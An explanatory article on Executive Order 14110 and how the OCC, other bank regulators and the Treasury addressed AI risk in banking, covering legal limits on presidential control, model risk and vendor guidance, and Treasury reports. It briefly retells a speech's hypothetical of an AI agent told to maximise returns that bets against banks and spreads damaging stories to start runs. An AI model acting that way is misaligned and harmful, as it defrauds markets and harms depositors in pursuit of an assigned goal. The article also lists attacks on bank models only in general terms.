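# Executive Order 14110 on AI and the OCC's Oversight of Banks

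## What the order asked of bank regulators, and why it could not command them

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). He signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register concern matters far from banking, such as biological weapons, federal hiring and the labelling of synthetic images. In the few passages on finance, Biden set a deadline for the Treasury but only invited the bank regulators to act.

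The order used Congress's existing definition of "AI" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. This broad definition fits a model that scores loan applicants about as well as it fits a chatbot, so the order's financial passages covered tools that banks had used for years.

### The regulator and its powers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a Treasury bureau that charters, regulates and supervises national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. Congress made it responsible, in the U.S. Code section *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, for keeping those institutions safe and sound, making sure they obey the law, and securing fair access and fair treatment for their customers.

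The OCC supervises banks, meaning that its examiners inspect their finances, systems and controls on a continuing basis. It also publishes guidance on what it regards as sound practice, writes regulations, and brings enforcement actions. The difference between guidance and regulation matters a good deal for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) explains that a regulation has the force of law. But an agency can write one only where Congress has given it the power, and it must follow the procedures Congress lays down. Guidance requires less procedure and is not legally binding. A bank that departs from guidance does not break the law by doing so, but it then has to argue with its examiner, which it may well prefer to avoid.

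An executive order is a written instruction from the President to executive branch officials about how to use powers they already hold. It cannot give them new ones. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, restated this limit in *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2019). It said that a President's supervision must conform to statute and that he generally cannot require an agency to cross boundaries set by Congress. Section 13 of Biden's order similarly required officials to act consistently with existing law, left every agency's statutory authority intact, and gave nobody a right to sue to enforce the order. The order's financial passages put no duty on banks, and any such duty would have had to come from a regulator using its own powers.

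### The passages on finance

Section 8(a) is the central one. It is a single sentence of about 110 words, addressed to "independent regulatory agencies" in general, and it mentions neither the OCC nor banks. Biden encouraged these regulators to consider:

- using their "full range of authorities" to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, which for a bank regulator includes examination and enforcement as well as rules;
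- using the same authorities against other risks from AI, including risks to financial stability, meaning trouble that spreads through the financial system instead of staying inside one bank;
- writing new regulations;
- emphasising or clarifying where existing regulations and guidance already apply to AI;
- clarifying that a firm must vet, and then keep monitoring, any outside AI service it uses;
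- emphasising or clarifying what they require and expect on the transparency of AI models and on a firm's ability to explain its use of them.

Only one item on that list is about making new law, and half of the list is clarification. The wording on explanation is also narrower than it first looks, because it refers to explaining the *use* of a model. A bank might do that by describing what the model is for, what data goes in and who checks the results. Explainability in the stricter sense means being able to say why the model gave a particular applicant a low score, and a bank could provide the first kind of explanation without the second. Biden let each regulator decide which to expect.

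He also left nearly everything else to the agencies. He only "encouraged" them, "as they deem appropriate", to "consider" acting, and the sentence contains no deadline or request for a report. An agency could meet the request by considering action and deciding against it.

Section 4.3(a) deals with critical infrastructure, which includes the financial system. Within 90 days, and every year afterwards, the agencies that regulate such infrastructure had to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of how AI might expose it to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Biden encouraged the independent regulators to contribute. The Treasury Secretary had 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to publish a report on how financial institutions could best manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks, and the Treasury released it that month.

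The same section contained the only route by which voluntary advice might have become binding rules. Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into its safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. Once those guidelines were complete, White House officials had another 240 days to coordinate agencies' work on making them mandatory, in whole or in part. Biden encouraged the independent regulators to consider whether to mandate guidance in their own fields. If Homeland Security had used all its time, the 240 days would have run out on 23 December 2024, only four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

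Section 7.3(b), on bias in housing and consumer lending, is much more specific. Biden encouraged the directors of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider requiring the firms they regulate to test underwriting models for bias or disparities affecting protected groups. He asked them to consider the same for automated property appraisals. The section omits the OCC without explanation, although national banks also underwrite mortgages. For the OCC, the only part of the order that addressed discriminatory lending was the general reference to discrimination in section 8(a).

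### How a definition took the OCC out

The difference in treatment comes from section 3(a), where Biden defined "agency". He started from the definition in 44 U.S.C. 3502(1), which covers the executive departments and expressly includes the independent regulatory agencies. He then excluded the independent regulatory agencies. Section 3502(5) names nineteen, including the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the OCC. Congress wrote that list for the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law about the forms and questionnaires that agencies impose on the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that drafters of other statutes and executive orders have since borrowed it.

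Congress added the OCC to the list in section 315 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law, with effect from 22 July 2010. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section shows no later change to its listing. Until the 2010 change took effect, the OCC was simply part of an executive department. If a President had signed an order with the same wording in 2009, its commands to "agencies" would have covered the OCC along with the rest of the Treasury.

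Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in 2023, used "shall" to bind the Treasury Secretary but could only encourage the OCC, a bureau inside the Secretary's own department. Section 7.3(c) uses both verbs in one sentence about guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising for housing and credit. Under it, the housing secretary, a cabinet member, "shall" issue the guidance, while the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. The two officials had the same task and differed only in legal status. The White House AI Council, which Biden created to coordinate the work, followed the same pattern. The Treasury Secretary was a member, but the head of an independent regulator could attend only if the chair designated or invited that person.

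### Whether the law required this restraint

Biden could not command the OCC under the order as written, because he had defined its terms to exclude the OCC from its commands. He probably could have written the order to bind the OCC, up to a point.

The obvious legal obstacle, 12 U.S.C. 1, is weaker than it looks. The statute places the Comptroller under the "general direction" of the Treasury Secretary, but the Secretary may not delay or block the Comptroller's rules or intervene in the Comptroller's cases, including enforcement, unless a law specifically allows it. These limits apply to the Secretary, not the President, and the statute does not prohibit asking the Comptroller for a rule.

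The next section of the same title further weakens the Comptroller's position. The Comptroller serves five years "unless sooner removed by the President", who must give the Senate his reasons. The Office of Legal Counsel pointed out in 2019 that no statute limits those reasons. The President could therefore remove a Comptroller for refusing an instruction.

The Congressional Research Service lists six common marks of agency independence, and the OCC lacks the most important ones. Many independent agencies have a board, but the OCC has a single head, who can be dismissed without cause. A statute lets it send testimony and legislative proposals to Congress without clearing them with the White House budget office. Its exemption from White House review of its rules was less secure in 2023, because Presidents had granted it by executive order and could withdraw it the same way. The OCC also takes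 no appropriations from Congress, though this protects it more from Congress than from the President.

Presidents before Biden had long refrained from commanding independent regulators. Ronald Reagan in 1981 and Bill Clinton in 1993 required agencies to submit important rules for White House review but exempted the independent ones, though lawyers in both administrations thought including them would have been lawful. The Congressional Research Service, in *OMB Issues New CRA Guidance, Potentially Changing Relationship with Independent Agencies*, reports that Reagan is widely understood to have held back out of respect for Congress's decision to make these agencies independent. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that the White House may have lacked the power, or that no administration may have wanted to assert it and lose in court. In April 2019, Bloomberg Opinion's *Trump Seeks More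 Control of Fed, SEC and Other Agencies* still counted presidential control of these agencies among the great unresolved questions of American law.

Six months later the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President could order independent agencies to submit to rule review. The White House had already given them milder orders. Clinton's Executive Order 12866 requires independent regulators to send the White House an annual agenda and plan of the rules they are working on. In 2019 the budget office had also told them to submit guidance, as well as formal rules, for a decision on whether it counted as "major" under the Congressional Review Act, as American Banker reported in *Regulators instructed to clear new policies with White House*. So the White House can give orders to independent regulators, at least about procedure.

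The President's power to dictate the substance of a rule is less certain. The 2019 opinion relies heavily on the agency keeping the final decision about its own rule after the review. In its 1995 advice about the Social Security Administration, the same office said that protection from removal might limit a President's power to dictate a particular policy position, and in 2009 it warned that extending rule review to independent agencies might be "legally controversial". Biden could therefore have told the OCC, with fairly strong legal support, to consider a rule on AI and report back in writing by a fixed date. An instruction to adopt a particular rule would have been riskier, and the OCC would still have needed authority from Congress and had to follow the normal rulemaking procedure.

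One practical reason for the softer wording may be that section 8(a) addressed every agency on the list, and some had much stronger protection from presidential control than the OCC. Governors of the Federal Reserve can be removed only for cause, and in 2023 the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* still allowed Congress to protect members of commissions in the same way. Using "encouraged" would have let the drafters address all nineteen agencies without working out how much control the President had over each. This is a guess, since the order does not explain the wording.

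In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the President must be able to dismiss at will those who exercise executive power under him. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, expects the ruling to end protection against dismissal without cause at most commissions that write binding rules and bring cases. In a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court preserved that protection for Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The rulings changed little for the Comptroller, who already lacked such protection. By then Trump had already chosen to command independent agencies rather than encourage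 them, in a February 2025 order.

### Whether encouragement was enough

The complaint against section 8(a) is that it set no deadline and named no official responsible, as Biden did elsewhere in the order. Missing a deadline in those other sections would have been visible. Under section 8(a), an observer could not distinguish a regulator who had considered AI carefully and decided against acting from one who had never read the order. Banks that wanted to know how well they had to understand a vendor's model had no date by which to expect an answer.

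Bank law already applied to AI before the order. Biden wrote in section 2(e) that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations" and listed financial services among the fields where consumer protection matters most. The OCC's duties do not depend on what tools a bank uses. A bank that turns applicants down because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, and the OCC did not need a presidential order to examine banks for such discrimination.

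The reply is right about the reach of the law. It is less helpful on third-party AI and explainability, because knowing that a rule covers a model does not tell a bank how much of the model it must understand or how much it may take on trust from the vendor. Biden had asked for clarification on both points. Firmer wording in the order would have led to a deadline and a public answer, but not to any particular rule, and the answer might have been that no new rule was needed.

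The soft wording also makes the order's effect hard to measure. Section 8(a) required no response, so the OCC had no reason to label any of its actions as one. When the OCC acted on AI after October 2023, the timing alone does not show that the order was the cause.

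## What the OCC and the other bank regulators did while the order was in force

When Biden signed the order, the OCC had already published something on nearly every banking subject in it, and most of what examiners could raise with a bank about AI predated the order. Over the next fifteen months, the OCC published a risk report with a page on AI, its acting head gave several speeches, and it joined other agencies in issuing one regulation that Congress had required years earlier.

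### What already applied in October 2023

The most important document was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April of that year. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score easily fits that definition, but a chatbot's written answer may not. The regulators added that banks should keep a "rigorous control process" over methods outside the definition. The two agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, as American Banker noted in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

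Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank acts on model output that is wrong or misused. For example, a lender's scoring model may contain a coding error, or the lender may apply a sound model to borrowers quite unlike those in the data used to build it.

The regulators wanted banks to document each model's purpose and theory during development, check that the data resembled their own customers, and test the model on extreme inputs as well as ordinary ones. Validation comes next, generally by people who neither built the model nor use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They examine whether the design makes sense, monitor the model once it is running, and compare its forecasts with what happened. For a scoring model, they could take a period whose data the developers had not used and check whether about as many borrowers defaulted as the model had predicted. Banks should review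 each model at least once a year. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or keep it under very tight constraints until it has resolved them.

For governance, directors and senior managers set the policy, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, and internal auditors check that staff follow the rules. The regulators called the general aim "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find a model's faults, a reason to look for them and enough standing to force a change.

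The same principles applied to models a bank bought. The bank should ask the vendor how it built the model, what its tests showed and where the model performs poorly. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. These methods work fairly well for a credit score, but how a bank would apply them to a general-purpose language model is less clear, because a paragraph of text has no obvious expected range.

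In August 2021 the OCC explicitly applied the guidance to AI. Its *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, lists fraud detection, chatbots and credit underwriting among banks' uses of AI. It says banks should manage an AI tool according to the risk of the task it performs, whether or not the tool counts as a model.

In the same handbook, the OCC wrote that the right level of explainability depends on how a bank uses the model and how much risk that use carries. For significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the bank should thoroughly understand how the model reached its conclusions. The OCC had therefore addressed explainability, at least in general terms, 26 months before Biden asked about it. It had not told banks which techniques would suffice or what to do if a vendor supplied too little documentation. It left examiners to discuss with a bank's managers the bank's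 approach, including any limitations and compensating controls.

Earlier in 2021 the OCC had joined four other regulators in asking the industry whether it needed more than this. The others were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the National Credit Union Administration. In their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, they picked out three difficulties:

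- Explainability, where they separated how a system works overall from how it arrived at one particular result. A bank might understand the first and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.
- Data, because a system generally reproduces the gaps and biases in whatever its developers trained it on.
- Dynamic updating, meaning that some systems go on changing after they enter service. A validator may have approved a version that no longer exists.

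The regulators asked whether clarification from them would help and took comments until 1 July 2021 (FDIC, 2021). In May 2022 Kevin Greenfield, the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk, gave a House task force a 16-page statement on AI risks and the agency's expectations of banks, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*. But more than two years after the comment period closed, the OCC still conceded that its existing guidance "may not expressly address AI use".

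The last major piece came on 6 June 2023, when the OCC issued the bulletin *Third-Party Relationships* (2023) and withdrew its earlier guidance on outside suppliers. The accompanying *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, sets out how a bank should manage a supplier through every stage of the relationship, with more effort where the risk is greater. A bank that hires an outside firm remains as responsible for safe and lawful conduct as if it had done the work itself. The agencies kept their definition of a business arrangement broad because such arrangements keep changing, so it covers a bank's purchase of AI services from an outside firm.

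In some of the 82 comment letters on the draft, commenters had asked for minimum standards or more specific expectations. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC replied that guidance imposes no new requirements. This was accurate but of little use to a small bank that wanted to know how hard to press an AI vendor for evidence.

### The risk report of December 2023

On 7 December 2023, 38 days after Biden signed the order, the OCC published its twice-yearly survey of risks to banks, the *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2023* (2023), which included a page on AI as a "special topic in emerging risks". There the OCC listed risks familiar from 2021: poor explainability, dependence on large amounts of data, bias, privacy, cyberattacks and reliance on outside firms. For generative AI, which produces text and other content, it added inaccurate answers that appear credible. Elsewhere in the report, it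 warned that a system trained on records of past discrimination may perpetuate that discrimination.

The OCC told banks to control these risks as they would those of any other technology, and added that existing standards still apply as technology advances. Biden had made nearly the same point in section 2(e) of the order, and in section 8(a) he had asked regulators to clarify where their existing rules applied. The page could easily be read as a reply to the order.

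There is little evidence for that reading. The OCC did not cite the order on that page, and the message matches its 2021 handbook. The reason it gave for taking up the subject was simpler. Companies had begun selling large language models, and generative AI had attracted a great deal of attention over the past year. The order may have been one reason the OCC included the page in the report, but the OCC would plausibly have written something similar without it. The OCC announced no new expectations of banks there and promised only to keep monitoring.

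### Hsu's case for gates and shared responsibility

Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu went further in his speeches. In spring 2024 he told the Consumer Bankers Association that AI could strengthen compliance with the law, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Hsu says AI could be a source of compliance strength during CBA* (2024). He made his most developed argument on 6 June 2024 at an AI conference held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the body of federal financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. He appeared by livestream, and the OCC (2024) released fuller written remarks the same day.

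In those remarks, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024), Hsu distinguished the danger of banks using AI badly from the danger of other people using it against them. He expected the first to arise if banks adopted AI faster than they developed controls, as had happened with derivatives before 2008 and with crypto before the failures of 2022. Because firms racing for market share find it very hard to tell when to slow down, he proposed deciding in advance where to stop and check.

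Hsu took the stopping points from the history of electronic trading. Computers first gave human traders information, then helped them act faster, and eventually executed trades themselves under instructions that programmers had written. Each step needed stronger controls than the one before, partly because automated trading made flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes, much more likely. Hsu thought AI was following the same path from input to "co-pilot" to agent. He thought a bank should have a gate between phases and open it only after putting proper controls in place and settling who is accountable.

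A bank that applied Hsu's phases to lending might first let an AI system summarise an applicant's finances for a loan officer, then let it recommend a decision, and only later let it decide. This would commit the bank to pausing at each gate before competition made pausing harder. However, Hsu called the phases conceptual and did not say what controls would be adequate at any gate. He also did not discuss the risk that a vendor can turn an assistant into an agent with a software update, which could take a bank through a gate without the bank having decided to go through it.

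The second danger Hsu described was fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. Cheap voice cloning could already fool relatives and some biometric systems, and a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market in 2023. Hsu also imagined an AI agent instructed to maximise stock returns. The agent identifies that the worst crashes accompany bank runs and that bad news can start a run, so it bets against several banks and spreads damaging stories about them. Hsu presented this scenario as plausible but did not estimate its likelihood.

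Hsu's speech also addressed who should be held responsible when AI makes mistakes. A Canadian tribunal had held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement fare. Hsu said the outcome made intuitive sense, but that the airline was far less able to fix the chatbot than the company running the underlying language model. He called it "suboptimal and unsustainable" for the party most able to fix a problem to bear little responsibility for it.

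Hsu proposed borrowing an approach from cloud computing, in which the provider and the customer divide security tasks according to the service the customer buys. An AI version would assign duties across the infrastructure, the model and the application that a customer sees. He suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could work out the details. He doubted that contracts and lawsuits would be enough to enforce such a scheme. He listed alternatives, including industry self-regulation and splitting losses, as Britain does when fraudsters trick customers into sending payments.

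This is hard to reconcile with the guidance the OCC had jointly issued a year earlier, under which a bank remains fully responsible no matter what it buys. Hsu did not propose changing that guidance, and a speech could not have changed it. The guidance therefore still applied to banks in June 2024, although their regulator had acknowledged that it was unsatisfactory.

Hsu was no clearer about the need to explain AI decisions. A bank chief executive had told him that an AI model could safely extend credit cards to a significant share of the people the bank normally refused, but that nobody could easily explain the model's decisions. Hsu asked whether wider access to credit could make up for uncertain fairness. He didn't answer the question, though the law had already answered part of it. He cited a CFPB circular of 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, in which the bureau said that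 lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on an opaque AI model.

Hsu did not cite the order either, and his main idea predates it. BankBeat reported that in June 2023 he urged banks to develop AI in "tightly controlled stages". His 2024 remarks connect to the order only indirectly, by citing the Treasury's March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity, which section 4.3 of the order required. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spoke at the same conference. According to Brookings, a Washington research institution, she said that model risk guidance and third-party risk management could help with AI, but acknowledged that AI also raised new issues.

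### The supervision plan and the home-valuation rule

Each year the OCC publishes its priorities for bank examiners. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Bank Supervision Operating Plan*, which was in force when Trump revoked the order, mentions AI once. Under enterprise change management, the OCC told examiners to assess a bank's governance and controls when it makes significant changes, and gave new products and services that use AI as one example, alongside cloud computing and distributed ledgers.

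The OCC (2024) did not include AI among the areas of heightened focus that it announced with the plan on 1 October. It did single out climate-related financial risk, on which examiners were to carry out targeted examinations at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Examiners could still reach AI through fair lending, cybersecurity and vendor reviews, which were on the list, so its absence does not mean that they ignored it. But nothing in the plan indicates that the order had raised AI's priority.

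In 2024 the OCC and several other federal regulators also adopted one new rule that bears on AI. It covers automated valuation models, the software that estimates a home's value when a lender is considering a mortgage. Lenders that use it must have quality controls that support a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest, provide for random testing and comply with anti-discrimination law. Congress had required most of these controls in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the regulators added the one on discrimination.

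The discrimination control resembles Biden's request in section 7.3(b) on bias in automated appraisals, but the regulators had already included it in the rule they proposed in June 2023, before he signed the order. Lenders did not have to comply with the rule until after the order was revoked.

### The regulators' own use of AI

Biden had also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set requirements for the government's own use of AI, which it did in Memorandum M-24-10. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* cites the order by number. This is the clearest reference to the order, but the plan has nothing to do with supervising banks.

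The Federal Reserve set up an AI programme in early 2024 and appointed a chief AI officer to run it. Staff must report their uses of AI for an inventory, and the programme reviews whether each use could affect people's rights or safety. A use that could do so cannot go ahead without the officer's approval, a waiver or an extension from the budget office. Staff who break the policy can lose their jobs. Bankers would have recognised much of this, since the 2011 guidance had called for banks to have an inventory, a review before use and somebody with authority to restrict a model.

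The order was not the only reason for the Federal Reserve's plan, which the Federal Reserve wrote also satisfied section 104(c) of the AI in Government Act. It therefore did not have to rely on the order, whose definition of "agency" excluded it. It is unclear whether the OCC filed its own plan or was covered by the Treasury's.

The OCC was building AI tools while the order was in force. FedScoop's *The Comptroller of the Currency looks to level up its generative AI* described a request to contractors with responses due by 8 January 2025, twelve days before the order was revoked. The agency was about to put a text tool called OCC-Chat into service and had prototypes for analysing documents and public comments. It wanted help to maintain and improve these systems and expected substantial growth over five years, and the reasons FedScoop reported were operational.

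### The requests and the responses

The table lists Biden's six requests in section 8(a) alongside the regulators' main actions. Biden didn't require the regulators to respond, so the lack of a citation to the order is fairly weak evidence that it didn't influence an action. A start date before October 2023, when Biden issued the order, is much stronger evidence.

| Request in section 8(a) | What regulators did | Relation to the order |
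|---|---|---|
| Protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy | CFPB circular on reasons for refusing credit, September 2023 | Came before it |
| | Fair lending priorities in the OCC plan for fiscal 2025 | Followed without citing it |
| Address other risks, including financial stability | OCC risk report, December 2023 | Followed; AI page does not cite it |
| | Hsu on gates and AI-enabled attacks, June 2024 | Followed without citing it; he had urged controlled stages in June 2023 |
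| Consider new regulations | Home-valuation rule, 2024 | Began before it |
| Clarify where existing rules and guidance apply to AI | OCC handbook, 2021 | Came before it |
| | OCC risk report, December 2023 | Followed; AI page does not cite it |
| Clarify the duty to vet and monitor outside AI services | Joint guidance from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, June 2023 | Came before it |
| | Hsu on shared responsibility, June 2024 | Followed without citing it |
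| Clarify expectations on transparency and explanation | Joint request for information and OCC handbook, 2021 | Came before it |

The Federal Reserve's compliance plan is the only document here that cites the order, and it answers none of the six. The OCC issued no new guidance on vendors or explanation while the order was in force, although these were the two subjects where banks had the most to gain from a clearer answer. In January 2025, a bank that wanted to know how well it had to understand a vendor's model would have consulted the same documents as in June 2023.

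## Treasury's reports on AI in finance, 2024 to 2026

The order's clearest result in finance was the cybersecurity report that section 4.3 required from the Treasury. The department released it on 27 March 2024, a day before the deadline (U.S. Treasury, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity*, 2024). The Treasury then published more about AI than Biden had asked for, and was still working on ideas from the first report a year after Trump revoked the order.

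### The cybersecurity report of March 2024

U.S. Treasury officials held 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023 for *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). Participants included banks ranging from JPMorgan Chase to small lenders such as Passumpsic Bank, as well as technology companies, anti-fraud specialists and trade associations. The Treasury also attached a paper by the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that had held its own discussions to inform the report. The Treasury described the report's findings as participants' perceptions, not as an authoritative assessment. That caution was justified because banks were describing their own controls and some of the other participants sold products to address the risks under discussion.

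The Treasury distinguished attacks that use AI from attacks on a bank's own AI. Criminals can use AI to write convincing phishing messages, find weaknesses in software, spread disinformation, and alter malicious code so that filters for known patterns miss it. An attacker who targets a bank's model may corrupt its training data, extract confidential data from the model, or craft an input that produces the output the attacker wants. The attacker may also steal the model by querying it repeatedly and building an equivalent.

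Financial institutions consistently named impersonation as a chief concern. In 2024 fraudsters reportedly posed as a company's chief financial officer and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. AI can imitate a voice, a face on video and the rhythm of someone's typing, all of which banks had used to check identity. The Treasury warned that a live video call with a known client might no longer be enough to confirm identity. Most institutions said successful attacks so far had mainly involved social engineering and false identities, and that attacks on models were still largely experimental. Many of the experts thought banks could manage most AI risks like other IT risks, though the Treasury expected attackers to have the advantage at first.

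### Small banks, fraud data and vendors

One firm told the Treasury that it had about 400 employees working on AI to prevent fraud. Smaller firms said they lacked the staff to build their own models and relied entirely on vendors. Some had trouble getting their own data from the companies that run their core banking systems.

Differences in data widened the gap between large and small banks. Fraud models are trained on records of past fraud, and large banks have far more of these records. One large firm estimated that models trained entirely on its own historical data had cut fraud by 50%. The Treasury thought fraudsters blocked by such models would probably target smaller institutions instead. Financial firms had shared information about cyberattacks through an industry centre since 1999, but they had no comparable clearinghouse for information about fraud. The Treasury suggested that the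 government's fraud reports could help train models, with privacy safeguards. Several interviewees thought that without help for small institutions, the industry might consolidate around the large ones.

Banks also wanted vendors to supply a standard description of each generative AI product, similar to a nutrition label. It would state what data the developer used to train the model, where that data came from, and what would happen to anything the bank entered. This would help with privacy and legal liability, but it would not show whether the model gives good answers, so a bank would still have to test it. The Treasury promised only to consider with other agencies whether to explore the idea further.

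The Treasury's advice on what to ask vendors was more immediately useful. It suggested that banks ask vendors to notify them of changes to products that use AI and to describe any underlying third-party models. A bank whose vendor agreed to give notice would at least learn of a software update that turned an assistant into an agent.

Most firms found it difficult to make advanced models explainable in the stricter sense and were limiting generative AI to tasks unlikely to need an explanation. The Treasury largely endorsed this approach. It wrote that until researchers found a workable way to explain such models, banks should set practices for using them without explanations, which could include using them only where no explanation is necessary. This amounts to advising banks to wait before using such models for lending.

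The Treasury proposed no new bank rules. It wrote that existing law and guidance apply to AI even where they do not mention it, and cited the 2011 guidance on models and the 2023 guidance on third parties. But it gave more detail than the OCC had on what a bank should do when a vendor supplies little documentation. It said the bank should keep evidence of its own testing, and that frequent, detailed monitoring of the model's results can partly make up for what the bank does not know about the design. This advice was arguably closer to a usable answer than anything the OCC published while the order was in force, although OCC examiners did not have to follow it.

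The U.S. Treasury took no position on whether the existing rules had gaps. All the participants said the rules left room for prudent innovation, but some institutions reported that their risk management frameworks might not be adequate for generative AI. Several thought smaller institutions might benefit from more detailed guidance, while larger ones typically preferred flexibility. This is unsurprising, since a firm with hundreds of AI specialists can work out for itself what a general principle requires.

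### The wider inquiry of 2024

On 12 June 2024 the U.S. Treasury (2024) asked the public about the uses, opportunities and risks of AI across the financial sector. The order had some influence on this inquiry but did not require it. The Treasury had said in its March report that it was looking for ways to consult the public more deeply. The Treasury received 103 comment letters and reported on them that December in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024), weeks before Trump revoked the order.

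Respondents said financial firms used AI in virtually every function, though much of it was older machine learning. They cited a survey in which 78% of institutions were implementing generative AI for at least one purpose. Some banks were reluctant to use generative AI to communicate with customers, because they could be liable for wrong answers.

Respondents agreed less on remedies. Some wanted regulators to approve customer-facing AI before launch, while others thought existing privacy and consumer laws were sufficient. Some wanted access to vendors' models, while others warned that too much disclosure could help attackers or expose trade secrets. Respondents also pointed out that a firm may lack the bargaining power to make a vendor accept its standards. This is a weakness in the 2023 guidance, which holds the bank responsible even then.

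The Treasury made five recommendations:

- governments, regulators and industry should keep working together on consistent standards;
- they should look for gaps in existing rules, including differences in how regulators supervise banks and nonbanks;
- financial regulators should coordinate on improving risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect of firms;
- agencies and industry should share more information about AI;
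- firms should check each use of AI against existing law before deploying it, and again periodically.

The Treasury's most specific suggestions for regulators were that they could clarify how the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits with their own expectations, and how to assess AI for discriminatory effects, including how to look for a less discriminatory model that does the same job. Biden had asked for much the same kind of clarification in section 8(a) almost fourteen months earlier. His own Treasury was still recommending it, which is fairly good evidence that the regulators had not provided enough.

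### How AI could threaten financial stability

FSOC, the council of regulators that includes the OCC, first identified AI as a risk in its December 2023 annual report (Insurance Journal, 2023). Biden's order had mentioned financial stability about six weeks earlier, but FSOC presumably had its report well under way by then. The council recommended that its members monitor the technology and was concerned about herd behaviour, according to National Mortgage News' *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*.

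FSOC held its conference on AI the following June and repeated the advice on monitoring in its 2024 annual report. That year, according to the U.S. Treasury, it also asked Congress for legislation to ensure that regulators could examine and take enforcement action against the outside firms that serve financial institutions.

The case for such powers begins with the limits of ordinary supervision. An examiner can check whether one bank has chosen and tested its model sensibly, but the financial system can still become fragile if many banks sensibly choose the same provider. Large generative models need so much data, computing power and money that only a few companies build them, so many banking products may depend on the same handful of models. If one provider fails, banks with no other connection to each other could lose a service at the same moment.

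Herding could cause trouble even if every system worked as designed. Suppose many firms use similar models trained on similar data. If prices fall, the models may all recommend selling, which would push prices down further and lead the models to recommend more selling. Ordinary validation could miss this risk because comparing a model's forecasts with past results does not show how many competitors rely on a similar model.

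Respondents to the Treasury proposed introducing AI systems in stages, adding circuit breakers to limit the damage from a system that goes wrong, and making more use of open-source tools. Some also wanted regulators to certify AI systems. One respondent objected that a licensing requirement could worsen concentration, presumably because large developers can bear the cost more easily.

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, also identified dependence on a few providers as a possible source of systemic risk. It added that limited data on firms' use of AI made such vulnerabilities hard to monitor. A year later, the FSB (2025) was still advising authorities on how to measure them, including by assessing how easily a firm could replace a critical supplier. The mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence does not show how close the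 financial system is to either kind of failure.

### The Treasury's work after the revocation

The Treasury had already published the report that Biden's order required when the order was revoked. In December 2025, under Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) made economic growth and economic security its priorities and moved away from labelling many sectors as vulnerabilities, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025). Minutes from FSOC (2025) list AI as one of four areas of work under a plan that included a "pro-growth agenda". PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* reports that the new AI working group was to look for valuable uses of AI by government agencies and support discussion with industry.

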